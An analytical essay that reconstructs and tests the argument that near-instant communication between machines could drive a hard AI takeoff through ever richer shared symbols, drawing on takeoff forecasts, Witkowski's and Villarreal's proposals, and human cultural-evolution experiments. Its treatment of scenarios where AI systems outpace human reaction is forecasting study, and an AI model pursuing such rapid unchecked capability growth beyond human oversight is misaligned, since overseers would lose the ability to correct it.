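# Hard takeoff through communication speed: could near-instant exchange between machines drive runaway growth in the complexity of their symbols?

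## What the argument says and what it needs

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" means the transition from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes only minutes, hours or days. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better machine, and so on. Most later writers describe the runaway process as a system rewriting its own code or doing its own research.

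Communication between machines might also drive a hard takeoff. Machines can send each other messages with very little delay, which might let them coin and share compressed concepts far faster than people do. A compressed concept is a symbol that replaces a longer description the receiver already knows or can rebuild. For example, a banker who says "mortgage" to another banker saves a page of explanation. If each new layer of such concepts made the next layer come sooner, capability could grow explosively.

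No single work seems to state this argument from start to finish. The version below is a reconstruction, and its parts come from people who were mostly arguing about something else. It has five premises:

1. Machines exchange messages with almost no delay and at high bandwidth.
2. Faster exchange makes them coin and adopt new compressed concepts faster.
3. The receivers share enough vocabulary to decode those concepts as the sender meant them.
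4. Richer symbols raise the ability to solve problems.
5. That gain speeds up the next round by enough for growth to accelerate.

If all five premises hold, and the fifth keeps holding over repeated, fast enough rounds, the result is a hard takeoff. Premise 1 follows almost directly from basic physics. Most of the argument's weaknesses are in premises 2 and 5.

### How fast is hard?

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses the minutes-to-days definition of hard takeoff and contrasts it with a soft takeoff, which takes many months or years. He admits that no precise boundary separates the two. He measures takeoff speed by how fast the systems' intelligence changes, regardless of what people outside notice. By that measure, if a population of machines coined ten million symbols overnight but could solve only the problems it could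 solve the day before, there would have been no takeoff, even though premise 2 would seem well supported.

Others define a hard takeoff differently. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes it as an AI gathering advantages so quickly that it dominates before humans have time to react. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two more definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, with "fast" covering minutes to days, "moderate" months to years and "slow" decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

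Some dramatic forecasts fall well short of the strict definition of a hard takeoff. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation of AI research, provided returns to research stayed at their historical level and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. That would be an enormous change, but it is closer to Bostrom's "moderate" takeoff than to his "fast" one, and it gives no reason to expect a takeoff over a weekend.

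### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the time between sending a message and its arrival. Bandwidth is how much information a channel carries per second. People call both "speed", but a channel can be good on one measure and poor on the other. A doorbell signal arrives almost instantly but carries about one bit. A van carrying 1,000 hard disks of 20 terabytes each on a ten-hour drive moves about 4.4 trillion bits per second, thousands of times more than a gigabit line, but its latency is ten hours.

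Machines do well on both counts. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, contrasts nerve fibres, which carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, with optical links between processors, which work at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. Those figures compare signals inside one mind. When people communicate with each other, they are held back by how slowly they read, think and type, since an email already crosses the world about as fast as any message between machines.

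The bandwidth gap is easier to quantify. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, cites an estimate of 60 bits per second for human talking or reading, which he rounds to 100, and compares it with roughly a billion bits per second for a computer. He then divides each side's computing power by its bandwidth to get an "embodiment factor", which is about 10 for a desktop computer and about 10^16 for a person. The figure for a person assumes that simulating a brain takes about a billion billion operations per second, a guess that Lawrence marks with a question mark. Whatever the exact figure, a person can pass on only a tiny fraction of what the brain computes, while a computer can pass on a good deal of what it computes.

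### Would cheap messages produce better concepts?

Premise 2 is less obvious once one asks why people compress what they say. Lawrence's answer is that they have to, because they have so little bandwidth. They put great effort into deciding what to say and modelling the listener, so that a few words can carry a lot. He gives the example of a film scene in which a man whose partner's mother has been seriously ill comes home, finds his partner silent on the sofa, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. She hears the kettle boil and bursts into tears, because she now knows that he has understood. Their shared history lets them communicate this with hardly any information.

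In *From AGI to ASI*, a long survey mainly from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss Lawrence's worry that machines with wide channels may never need such abstractions, and so may not learn to form them, or may form very different and less coarse ones. They reply that training on human data does seem to give models a working grasp of human abstractions, though they say it is unclear whether that is enough. They also say it is plausible that the culture of superintelligent machines would eventually evolve much faster than ours, because human culture has to pass through narrow channels, losing detail on the way, and machine culture would not. That reason doesn't support Premise 2, which requires machines to compress more, because it attributes their speed to skipping compression.

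Suppose, using invented numbers, that defining a new symbol to a receiver takes 2,000 bits and each later use saves 40 bits. After 2,000 / 40 = 50 uses, the savings equal the bits used to define it. In general, a symbol is worth coining if its number of uses exceeds the bits needed to define it divided by the bits saved per use.

Bandwidth doesn't appear in that rule, so the break-even point stays at 50 uses on any channel, but a faster channel reduces the time saved beyond that point. After 1,000 uses the net saving is 38,000 bits. That is more than six minutes of talk at Lawrence's 100 bits per second, which is well worth a new word, but only 38 millionths of a second at a gigabit per second. If working out the concept takes even a thousandth of a second of processing, the break-even point rises from 50 uses to about 25,000 on the fast channel and barely moves on the slow one.

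So premises 1 and 2 may conflict, and to judge how badly, it helps to consider latency and bandwidth separately. Low latency should favour new symbols. Two parties usually settle what a symbol means by trying it, misunderstanding each other and correcting, and they can do this more times per hour when replies are immediate. But high bandwidth weakens the motive to create new symbols in the first place, and which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

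One defense of the premise is that symbols reduce the work of thinking as well as the amount that must be transmitted. Bostrom notes that human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information at a time, so a good symbol lets a person think about something that would otherwise not fit. Machines can hold far more, but they still need computation for everything they process, and reasoning with a shorter description takes less of it. This defense seems right, but it changes the argument, because the pressure to form concepts then comes from the computation that thinking requires, and near-instant messages only help to spread the results.

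### The receiver's half

A symbol saves nothing if the receiver can't unpack it. Premise 3 is easy to grant for copies of one program. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. But he adds that direct transfer of memories requires standardised formats, so high-level content would not pass easily between just any two machine minds.

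This is harder when symbols are built in layers, each defined in terms of the one before, because a receiver that missed a layer can't interpret the later ones. A population of machines that coins concepts quickly must therefore share their definitions with every member just as quickly, or it will split into groups that can no longer understand one another. Adding a receiver also means sending the definitions again.

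### What richer symbols do and don't buy

"Symbol complexity" here means how much a system of symbols can express. It has three measures: vocabulary size, which is the number of distinct symbols; layers of definition, which is the number of steps from a symbol down to things nobody defines further; and the rules of combination, which govern what the symbols can express together. A system can rate high on one measure and low on another. A phone book has a huge vocabulary but no layers of definition. Ordinary numerals use only ten symbols, but one rule about position lets them express every whole number.

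Depth is the measure of complexity that makes the growth seem explosive. If every symbol names a combination of four symbols from the layer below, a first-layer symbol covers 4 basic elements, a second-layer symbol 16, and a third-layer symbol 64. A tenth-layer symbol covers 4^10 = 1,048,576 basic elements but takes no longer to write or send than a first-layer one.

*Compression is all you need* (2026) measures this effect in MathLib, a large library of formal mathematics. It compares the length of each entry as written with its length after replacing every defined term with its definition, repeatedly, until only primitive terms remain. The written length stays roughly constant however many layers of definitions an entry rests on, while the unpacked length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry unpacks to about 10^104 primitive terms, which no mind or machine could handle without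 the layers of definitions.

But naming a tenth-layer symbol doesn't show whether its million elements belong together, or whether anything true or useful follows from combining them. Coining names is easy, and there are always far too many combinations to name. Even 100 symbols give 3,921,225 different sets of four, nearly all of them useless. The hard part is finding the few useful ones, and faster messages help with that search only to the extent that communication delays were slowing it.

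*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) remarks that even artificial agents a billion times faster than people would have to keep to the parts of mathematics that compress well, because they would be no better than people at handling a proof of 10^100 steps. This is good evidence for premise 4, since it means agents would need sound concepts at any speed, but it also means that speed can't replace those concepts.

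Outside mathematics, the argument faces a further problem, which Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier" and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They think a modern model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity if its training text were just as large but contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. On this hypothesis, current models recombine concepts that people extracted from the world and don't extract new ones. Even a system that could extract new concepts would have to check them against physical reality, and chemical reactions can't be hurried. Genewein and colleagues offer this only as a possible limit, and they think large collectives of AI systems might get far past human level despite it. The limit matters less in mathematics and software, where a machine can do the checking itself.

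### One gain or many

Suppose a research team, human or machine, works in 100-hour cycles and spends 20 of those hours waiting for messages. Removing all the waiting would shorten each cycle to 80 hours, a speed-up of 100 / 80 = 1.25. Further improvements in communication could not increase the speed-up, because no waiting would be left.

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs that run on many processors. Sotala gives the speed-up as 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the work that can be split among *n* processors. The same formula applies when any part of a job gets *n* times faster. With *f* = 0.2, making messages ten times faster gives a speed-up of 1.22, and making them infinitely fast raises it only to 1.25. To get a tenfold speed-up from communication alone, the team would need to have spent 90 of its 100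 hours waiting.

The obvious objection is that nobody would keep the same team if communication became faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, also discusses two other relevant laws. Brooks's law, which concerns late projects, is that adding people makes the burden of communication grow with the square of their number (ten people make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950). Gustafson's law, an optimistic response to Amdahl's, is that extra capacity goes into doing more work in the same time rather than the same work in less. If delay is what keeps groups small, removing it could allow much larger groups to work on much larger problems, and the figure of 1.25 doesn't include that benefit. The work would still have to be split into parts, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts the gain only for routine tasks, because on new ones extra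 agents end up waiting for one person's judgement.

Even a large gain of this kind happens only once. If nothing else improves, every later cycle will still take 80 hours. Premise 5 requires the new concepts to shorten the cycle repeatedly. If every cycle were 20 percent shorter than the one before, the cycles would take 100, 80, 64, 51 hours and so on. Any number of them would then fit into 500 hours, about three weeks, which would be a runaway in theory.

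The closest published idea to premise 5 is probably what Genewein and colleagues call "memetic" self-improvement, in which AI systems produce proofs, tools, notes and other material that saves effort for whichever system uses it next. A well-chosen concept fits that description, and it can spread without anyone retraining a model. Genewein and colleagues don't know whether this kind of self-improvement would accelerate sharply or die out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the general condition: progress accelerates when each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the resulting improvement (takeoff models call this return *r*). The paper adds that the slowest essential tasks take up a growing share of resources and eventually limit overall progress, and that lasting acceleration depends on efficiency gains, which let the same hardware do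 more research. New concepts would therefore not be enough if they only made harder problems solvable, without reducing the resources needed for any work.

Chan and colleagues list four things that could hold back an AI-driven acceleration: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They don't list waiting for messages. Faster communication could still matter indirectly, if it produced better concepts that led to fewer experiments or shorter training, but someone has to show that link. We therefore need to find out whether faster exchange produced a one-off gain or a self-reinforcing one wherever people or machines have sped up their communication.

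## Two proposals about the languages machines could build

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create minds greater than human ones, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected such minds to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem they were working on. He also suggested that the bandwidth of a connection might help determine where one self ends and another begins.

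This is an early version of premise 1, but Vinge was mostly describing what superhuman minds would be like once they existed. His runaway comes from Good's idea of machines that design better machines. He also thought that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman mind, and that the growth of the internet might produce one before anything else did. But he didn't explain how more bandwidth would lead to better concepts.

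Vinge also questioned how much speed alone could achieve. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks differently, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. The same doubt applies to communication, since letting dogs exchange barks instantly would not give them a more complex language.

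### Witkowski's proposal

*How hyperconnected AIs can invent new languages to learn faster than ever*, a 2018 blog post by the artificial-life researcher Olaf Witkowski, comes much closer to the argument. He writes that a species that learns only by natural selection gains information through the deaths of its members, while social animals can also pass on what they know without anyone dying. Witkowski expects a similar advance when intelligent machines share a network with extremely high bandwidth. They would design their own languages for particular problems, and these languages could change how the machines represent those problems. He compares such changes to phase transitions, which are abrupt changes like water freezing, and thinks they could bring sudden jumps in problem solving.

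The idea that notation affects what people can solve is sensible. Multiplying XLVII by XIX, for example, is harder than multiplying 47 by 19. So Witkowski has versions of premises 1, 2 and 4, but not premise 5. He expects faster learning and jumps in ability, but doesn't argue that each jump would make the next one come sooner. He also writes about bandwidth and the number of channels, but hardly discusses delay.

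### Codewords as spheres

To study such languages, Witkowski uses sphere packing, a branch of geometry that also describes codes able to survive noise.

If a channel carries *n* measurements at a time, each possible signal is a point in *n*-dimensional space. For example, a radio signal with an amplitude and a frequency carries two measurements, so it is a point on a plane. The sender and receiver pick some of these points as codewords, the signals they will use.

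Noise then shifts each signal by up to *r*. The receiver can still identify the codeword sent if only one codeword lies within *r* of the point that arrives. The balls of radius *r* around the codewords therefore must not overlap. Stronger signals take more energy, so these balls must also fit inside a larger ball, whose radius *R* depends on the power available. The best code is the one that fits the most balls inside it.

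The volume of a ball in *n* dimensions is proportional to the *n*th power of its radius. The big ball therefore has (*R*/*r*)^*n* times the volume of a small one and can't hold more small ones than that. If *R* is ten times *r*, the limits are:

| Dimensions | Most codewords possible | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 33 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 332 |

Real codes fall short of these limits because balls leave gaps when packed. In 24 dimensions, even the densest possible packing fills about 0.2 percent of space, but the gaps remove only roughly 9 of the 80 bits that the limit would allow.

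Both columns describe the same channel, but the number of codewords grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the bits per message grow only in proportion to it. With *R*/*r* = 10, each extra dimension adds one decimal digit to the message, so ten dimensions allow ten billion codewords for the same reason that ten digits allow ten billion phone numbers. Only the size of the vocabulary grows exponentially, and a larger vocabulary doesn't make the machines using it more intelligent.

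The sender and receiver would also have to agree on what the codewords mean. If each definition takes 2,000 bits, the invented figure from the earlier break-even example, defining 10^10 codewords one by one over a gigabit line would take about five and a half hours, which a machine could manage. Defining the 10^20 codewords of a 20-dimensional channel would take about six million years. A population with such a channel would therefore have to build most of its messages from smaller parts by rule, as people do. The useful question is how quickly it could find good parts and rules.

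### What the simulation tested

Witkowski built a simulation in which agents evolved codes of this kind. Each agent's genotype was a set of points, which served as its codewords. The agents sat in small-world networks, in which most links join neighbours but a few shortcuts keep any two agents only a few steps apart. An agent's score was the sum of the important messages it got through to others during its lifetime, over channels that Witkowski varied between 1 and 100 dimensions. A genetic algorithm then kept the more successful codes and made random changes to them each generation.

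The codes improved over the generations, moving towards denser packings. But Witkowski compared them with packings from a numerical optimiser, which treats the codewords as hard balls that slowly grow and push one another into place, and the evolved packings were worse across the whole range of experiments. Machines with access to such an optimiser might therefore do better to let it design their code and then distribute the result, rather than evolve the code themselves.

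He also found that packing density changed abruptly several times as the number of dimensions rose. These changes differ from the jumps in his proposal because they concern how tightly balls fit together in different spaces. He thinks they may be expected from known results on sphere packing, which cover dimensions up to 36.

Many of the codes were jammed, meaning the balls had locked one another into place. Witkowski suspects that this happens more when a code mixes balls of different dimensions, but he leaves the interpretation open. It is very uncertain whether something similar would happen in real machine languages, but if it did, it would count against runaway growth. A population with a jammed code couldn't move one symbol without moving its neighbours too, so the code would become harder to revise as it filled up.

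Witkowski calls the results preliminary but concludes from them that future minds may invent new linguistic structures and make unexpected leaps in problem solving. The simulation can't support the claim about problem solving. The agents' only task was to deliver messages, and Witkowski didn't measure whether they learned faster, solved anything, or made each improvement in fewer generations than the one before. He also gave the codewords no way to build on one another, so layers of definition couldn't appear. Experiments in which neural networks invent signals while doing a shared task come closer to testing his proposal.

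The post seems to have attracted little response, but some of Witkowski's later work does not fit it well. *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended?* (Witkowski and Ikegami, 2019) simulates a continuously evolving swarm of agents and reports that structures in the swarm produce meaningful novelty by filtering information through the bottleneck of their memory. This is much closer to Lawrence's view of human language, in which scarcity forces people to find good abstractions, than to the idea that wide channels will produce them. The paper also argues that increases in size and complexity push a swarm towards transitions in innovation, so a bigger network might still help, but the filtering seems to matter as well.

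A few years later Witkowski complained to the science writer George Musser that AI "plateaus". Musser (2022) explains in *Possibilities Without End and the Secret Value of Miscommunication* that a computer system may find a surprising solution to its task but then stops, whereas Witkowski wanted systems that would create new solutions forever. He was talking about the AI of 2022, which is now several generations old. Still, his complaint is relevant to the 2018 proposal, which assumes that machines will keep having new ideas. Without new ideas, they would have nothing new to name, however good their network is.

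### Villarreal's price for a sign

The blogger Nicolas Villarreal considers symbols at least as important as Witkowski does, but his forecast is nearly the opposite. *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Villarreal, 2024) proposes that an agent's intelligence depends on how many levels of signs it can create and hold in memory. A first-level sign stands for something the agent observes, and a higher-level sign connects other signs. These levels are close to the layers of definition the argument needs, so he accepts premise 4 almost by definition.

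His doubts come from the cost of processing signs. Villarreal, in *Structural Estimates of Human Computation*, borrows an idea from structural linguistics: a sign gets its meaning from its relations to all the other signs. "Dog" means what it does partly because "wolf" and "puppy" cover the neighbouring ground. Among *n* signs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. He assumes that taking in one sign involves every pair once for processing and once for learning, and he multiplies the two numbers together, which gives a cost per sign of

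(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)²

For a human, he multiplies a vocabulary of 20,000 words by five, for the five senses, to get 100,000 signs. At a reading speed of 2.8 words per second, the formula gives about 7 × 10^19 operations per second.

In 2026 he used this formula to argue that AI will level off. If intelligence is the number of signs an agent can hold, he reasoned, then steady gains in intelligence require exponential growth in computing power, so even machines that improved themselves would improve only at a steady rate. He expected them to plateau at about human level, partly because chips will soon stop shrinking, computation unavoidably produces heat, and evolution has probably already brought humans close to what is feasible.

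Villarreal's forecast would rule out a hard takeoff by any route, however fast machines communicate, but it doesn't follow from his formula. For large *n* the formula is roughly *n*⁴/4, so the computation required grows as the fourth power of the number of signs, not exponentially. Doubling the number of signs takes about 16 times as much computation, and a hundredfold increase in computation allows about 3.2 times as many signs. That growth is steep, but exponential growth is far steeper. If the computation required doubled with every new sign, ten new signs would multiply it by 1,024. Under Villarreal's formula, adding ten signs to a stock of 100,000 raises it by 0.04 percent.

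The difference changes the forecast. If the computing power required grows as the fourth power of the number of signs, and available computing power doubles every year, the number of signs doubles every four years, which is slower but still exponential. The formula also rises smoothly past 100,000 signs, so a plateau at human level would have to come from the limits on chips and heat or from the claim about evolution, each of which would need separate support.

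A runaway isn't ruled out even if the computation needed grows with the fourth power of the number of signs. But each doubling of the number of signs would have to make machines add effective computing power, through better hardware or more efficient software, more than 16 times as fast. This requirement is a special case of the general growth condition in takeoff models, and the formula alone doesn't settle whether richer symbols could ever meet it.

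Even the fourth power is doubtful, because it comes from multiplying two amounts of work that one would normally add. If a reader consults every pair once and then adjusts every pair once, the total is twice the number of pairs, or roughly *n*². Squaring the number of pairs would make sense only if every pair had to interact with every other pair, and Villarreal gives no reason to think so. With addition, doubling the signs takes 4 times as much computation, and a hundredfold increase in computation allows ten times as many signs. The human estimate also drops from 7 × 10^19 operations per second to about 3 × 10^10, which is too low to be believable and suggests that counting pairs isn't a good way to measure a brain.

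Independent estimates give little support to Villarreal's original figure. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that commissioned a long review, judges it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. That is 70,000 times less than his figure. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports estimates of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for emulating a brain at three levels of detail. His figure falls inside that range, but the range spans seven orders of magnitude, so this is weak support. His figure is also very sensitive to vocabulary size. He cites estimates from 9,000 to 40,000 words, and raising vocabulary size to the fourth power makes the result for the highest estimate about 390 times the result for the lowest.

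### Does every sign affect every other?

Both versions of the formula assume that every sign is connected to every other, but a new word shifts the meanings of only some old ones. When people started saying "landline", the meaning of "phone" changed, but the meaning of "butter" didn't. If each of 100,000 signs has meaningful links to 100 others, there are 5 million links instead of 5 billion, and doubling the vocabulary only doubles the number of links. Layered definitions are also sparse, since a symbol that combines four symbols from the layer below adds four links, however many other symbols exist.

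Villarreal compares the connections between signs to the weights of a neural network, but many current language models use only a fraction of their weights for each word they process. He partly concedes the point by treating his human figure as a guess at an upper limit, because a mind might save computation by keeping some groups of signs apart from others. This is reasonable, but it undermines his argument for a plateau, because an upper limit on the computation thinking needs can't show that thinking will need more than is available.

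Readers of Villarreal's 2024 essay had already questioned his definition of intelligence. One objected that once a system can compute anything, the depth of recursion it can reach only measures its hardware, whereas "intelligence" should also describe its software. Villarreal replied that he meant the levels of signs a system can create and store, which do depend on its software. Another pointed out that signs have no fixed level, since some fields of mathematics treat real numbers as basic objects and others define them as relations between rational numbers. Villarreal answered that these are two signs with the same name, since a person can know one without knowing the other.

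He may be right about that, but the objection is still a problem for anyone who wants to measure progress by levels, because a population of machines could keep adding levels just by redefining concepts it already had.

A ten-dimensional channel in Witkowski's proposal allows up to 10^10 codewords. If each were a separate sign, related to every other, then by Villarreal's formula taking in a single one would require about 2.5 × 10^39 operations, and a machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need some 80 trillion years. But Villarreal counts the signs an agent has to store and relate to each other, while Witkowski counts the distinct messages a channel can carry. The second count can be enormous when the first is small, which is why people can easily read ten-digit numbers using only ten digits and the rules for combining them. Neither proposal has a term for finding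 such rules, or for how much sooner a group might find them if its members could talk faster.

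## Human groups: does more exchange produce more complex culture?

Humans are the only known case in which shared symbols helped produce a long rise in capability. No one person could work out steel, calculus and antibiotics from nothing, but people can learn from those who came before. Human groups are therefore the obvious place to look for evidence that more exchange leads to richer concepts. They also complicate the argument that faster communication would drive runaway growth, because people made this progress while exchanging information very slowly.

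### How slow is human communication?

A common estimate is that speech carries 39 bits of information per second. It comes from a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by the linguist Christophe Coupé and his colleagues. The rate is the number of syllables per second multiplied by the information in each syllable, which is higher when the syllable is harder to predict. People produce around six syllables per second, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain holds words ready for speaking, so each syllable carries about 6.5 bits. Languages that are spoken faster put less information into each syllable, so the total stays at roughly 35 to 40 bits per second.

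So a denser language doesn't seem to let people say more per second, because they speak it more slowly. There is also no obvious reason to think that physicists today talk faster than farmers did three thousand years ago. If they don't, human knowledge grew because of what the symbols stood for and how many people used and stored them. That fits premise 4, that richer symbols help solve problems, but it also means that this growth didn't require a faster channel.

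In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate an even lower rate, about 10 bits per second, for almost everything people do. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

People who only have to look and remember do little better, so slow fingers don't seem to be the explanation. One record-breaking Rubik's cube solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or about 18 per second.

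Zheng and Meister estimate that English speech at a comfortable 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second, a third of Coupé's figure for what looks like the same activity. Part of the gap is probably due to context. The estimate of one bit per character assumes a reader who uses all the preceding text to guess the next letter. A count based on syllables and their immediate neighbours uses less context, so speech seems less predictable and the figure is higher.

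The figure of 10 bits per second also depends heavily on what counts as information. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the rate covers only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key slightly harder while typing adds no information, because the text stays the same. A pianist would presumably score higher, because force matters a great deal in playing. Zheng and Meister's list includes reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50, so 10 is a very rough average.

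They also consider the objection that people take in far more than they can report. One artist is famous for drawing whole cities from memory after a helicopter flight. But even if he got 1,000 buildings right, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have remembered only about 10,000 bits from a 45-minute flight, or 4 bits per second. This is a good answer for memory, but it is less convincing for activities like keeping one's balance, where people use information they don't remember.

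The exact number hardly matters to the takeoff argument, because a gigabit line is millions of times faster on any of these estimates. The cause of the limit matters more. Zheng and Meister think it lies in thought itself, and they predict that a brain implant of the kind Elon Musk wants would carry about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can already handle. If they are right, giving people a faster channel couldn't show what machines would do with one, because people couldn't use the extra speed. Researchers can still change who learns from whom and how soon, and they have done so in many experiments.

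### Do bigger groups keep better skills?

In cumulative culture, people inherit skills, improve them and pass them on, until the result is beyond what anyone could invent alone. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study of the BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people of central Africa, who use 32 medicinal plants. Gorillas use nine of these plants and chimpanzees six. No one in the study knew all 32, so the full knowledge was spread across the group.

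If groups hold knowledge in this way, bigger and better connected groups might hold more. They have more inventors and more people to learn from, useful ideas spread faster, and a skill is less likely to be lost when an expert dies. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this mathematically in 2004, using Tasmania as his example. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and Henrich argued that its small population then lost skills its ancestors had, such as making bone tools.

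In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the best of them is the next generation's teacher. The average change in skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is five times β, a group needs about 83 learners to hold on to its skills. A group of 1,000 improves by 2.5β per generation and a group of a million by 9.4β, so making the population a thousand times larger makes progress less than four times as fast.

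Faster rounds of copying help much more than larger populations. A population that completes ten rounds in the time another takes for one will improve ten times as fast. This supports premise 2, but a round includes practising the skill as well as hearing about it, and faster messages shorten only the hearing.

However, the model does not support premise 5. If *N*, α and β stay the same, every round adds the same amount of skill, so skill grows steadily, however quick the rounds are. Even if the population doubled every round, each gain would exceed the previous one by only 0.69β, and skill would grow with the square of the number of rounds. For skill to grow exponentially, the population would have to multiply by the same factor each time skill rose by a fixed amount.

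The formula also gives no change when copying is perfect. When a computer duplicates a file, nothing is lost, so α is zero, and the copies don't vary, so β is zero too. Henrich's learners improve because some of them make useful mistakes. Machines that copied each other exactly would need another source of new ideas.

Archaeologists and anthropologists disagree about whether population size matters as much as Henrich thought. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, cite studies on both sides. These include Kline and Boyd's "Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania" (2010) and Read's "Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity" (2012), which also covers Oceania, along with Tasmania and the Arctic. Another group estimated when each part of the world reached the population density of Europe at the start of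 the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. Signs of modern behaviour appeared at about that point in some regions but not in others. Even where larger populations had more complex tools, the tools may have caused the population growth by helping to feed more people.

A group's size and how well connected it is may also have different effects. In the simulation in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, larger populations kept more kinds of skill, while better connected ones became more proficient at fewer kinds. Proficiency jumped when each person had about five links. The takeoff argument depends more on connection than on size, so the experiments that change only the connections are more useful here.

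### When faster sharing makes a group worse

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman describe a simulation, published in 2007, in which agents try to solve a complex problem and the less successful ones copy the more successful. Such problems are usually drawn as a landscape with many peaks, where height stands for the quality of a solution. An agent that only climbs can get stuck on a low peak. Groups with efficient networks, in which news reaches everybody in a few steps, did better at first because good solutions spread quickly. They did worse in the long run because everyone soon gathered on the same peak and stopped looking elsewhere.

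Lazer and Friedman also varied how fast information moved over the network, which is the closest thing in this literature to a test of latency. Faster information again improved the early results and worsened the final ones. So at least in this simulation, premise 1 holds and more speed leaves the group with poorer solutions.

Derex and Boyd found something similar with real people. They put 144 students into groups of six and gave each student 72 attempts to invent a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The six starting ingredients allow 56 combinations, two of which unlock new ingredients, A1 and B1. A1 leads to A2 and A3, and B1 leads to B2 and B3. Players have to combine A3 with B3 to get further, so the game has layers much like the layers of definition in the takeoff argument.

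In half of the groups, all six students saw one another's results after every attempt. The other groups consisted of three separate pairs for the first 36 attempts. After that, individual students occasionally visited another pair for three attempts and then went home. With 12 groups of each kind, the share that found each ingredient was:

| Ingredient found | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
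|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

Every group that found both went on to reach the fourth level, so seven of the partly connected groups did and none of the fully connected ones. The fully connected groups led early in the game. But in almost 70 percent of cases, students took up a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path, and going back to try the other meant accepting lower scores. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 attempts.

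Isolation didn't always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met. Derex and Boyd also made it easy to learn from others, whereas small isolated groups in the real world tend to lose skills. They expect the best arrangement to lie somewhere between isolation and full connection, and the title of a later paper, *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), puts the maximum at "intermediate levels of population fragmentation". Derex and Boyd also built the game so that progress required two separate lines of work. It isn't clear how often real research is like this, although they give examples such as the wheelbarrow, which combines a lever and a wheel.

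Under their explanation, separation should help only if new ideas travel between groups more slowly than the groups produce them. If machines both thought and exchanged messages a million times faster than people, this balance would stay the same, and separation would affect them as it affects human groups. If messages sped up much more than thought, every discovery would reach all the machines before any of them had gone far in another direction.

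### Why did Mason and Watts find the opposite?

Mason and Watts reached a different result in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), which reports 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. Players searched a desert map for hidden oil over 15 rounds and could see what their neighbours in the network had found. Mason and Watts compared eight networks and found that the efficient ones did better, even on a map designed to reward exploration. They concluded that the earlier simulations had made assumptions that don't match how people behave.

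Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. On the desert map, a player can jump from any point to any other, so a group stuck on a poor site can always find a better one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy game, players can reach most of the good solutions only after someone has made the earlier discoveries. Layers of concepts are more like the remedy game, because nobody can define a tenth-layer symbol without the nine layers below it.

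The length of the games may matter too. In both Lazer and Friedman's simulation and the remedy game, the well-connected groups were ahead at first. Fifteen rounds might be too few for the slower groups to catch up, but this is a guess without results from longer games on the same map.

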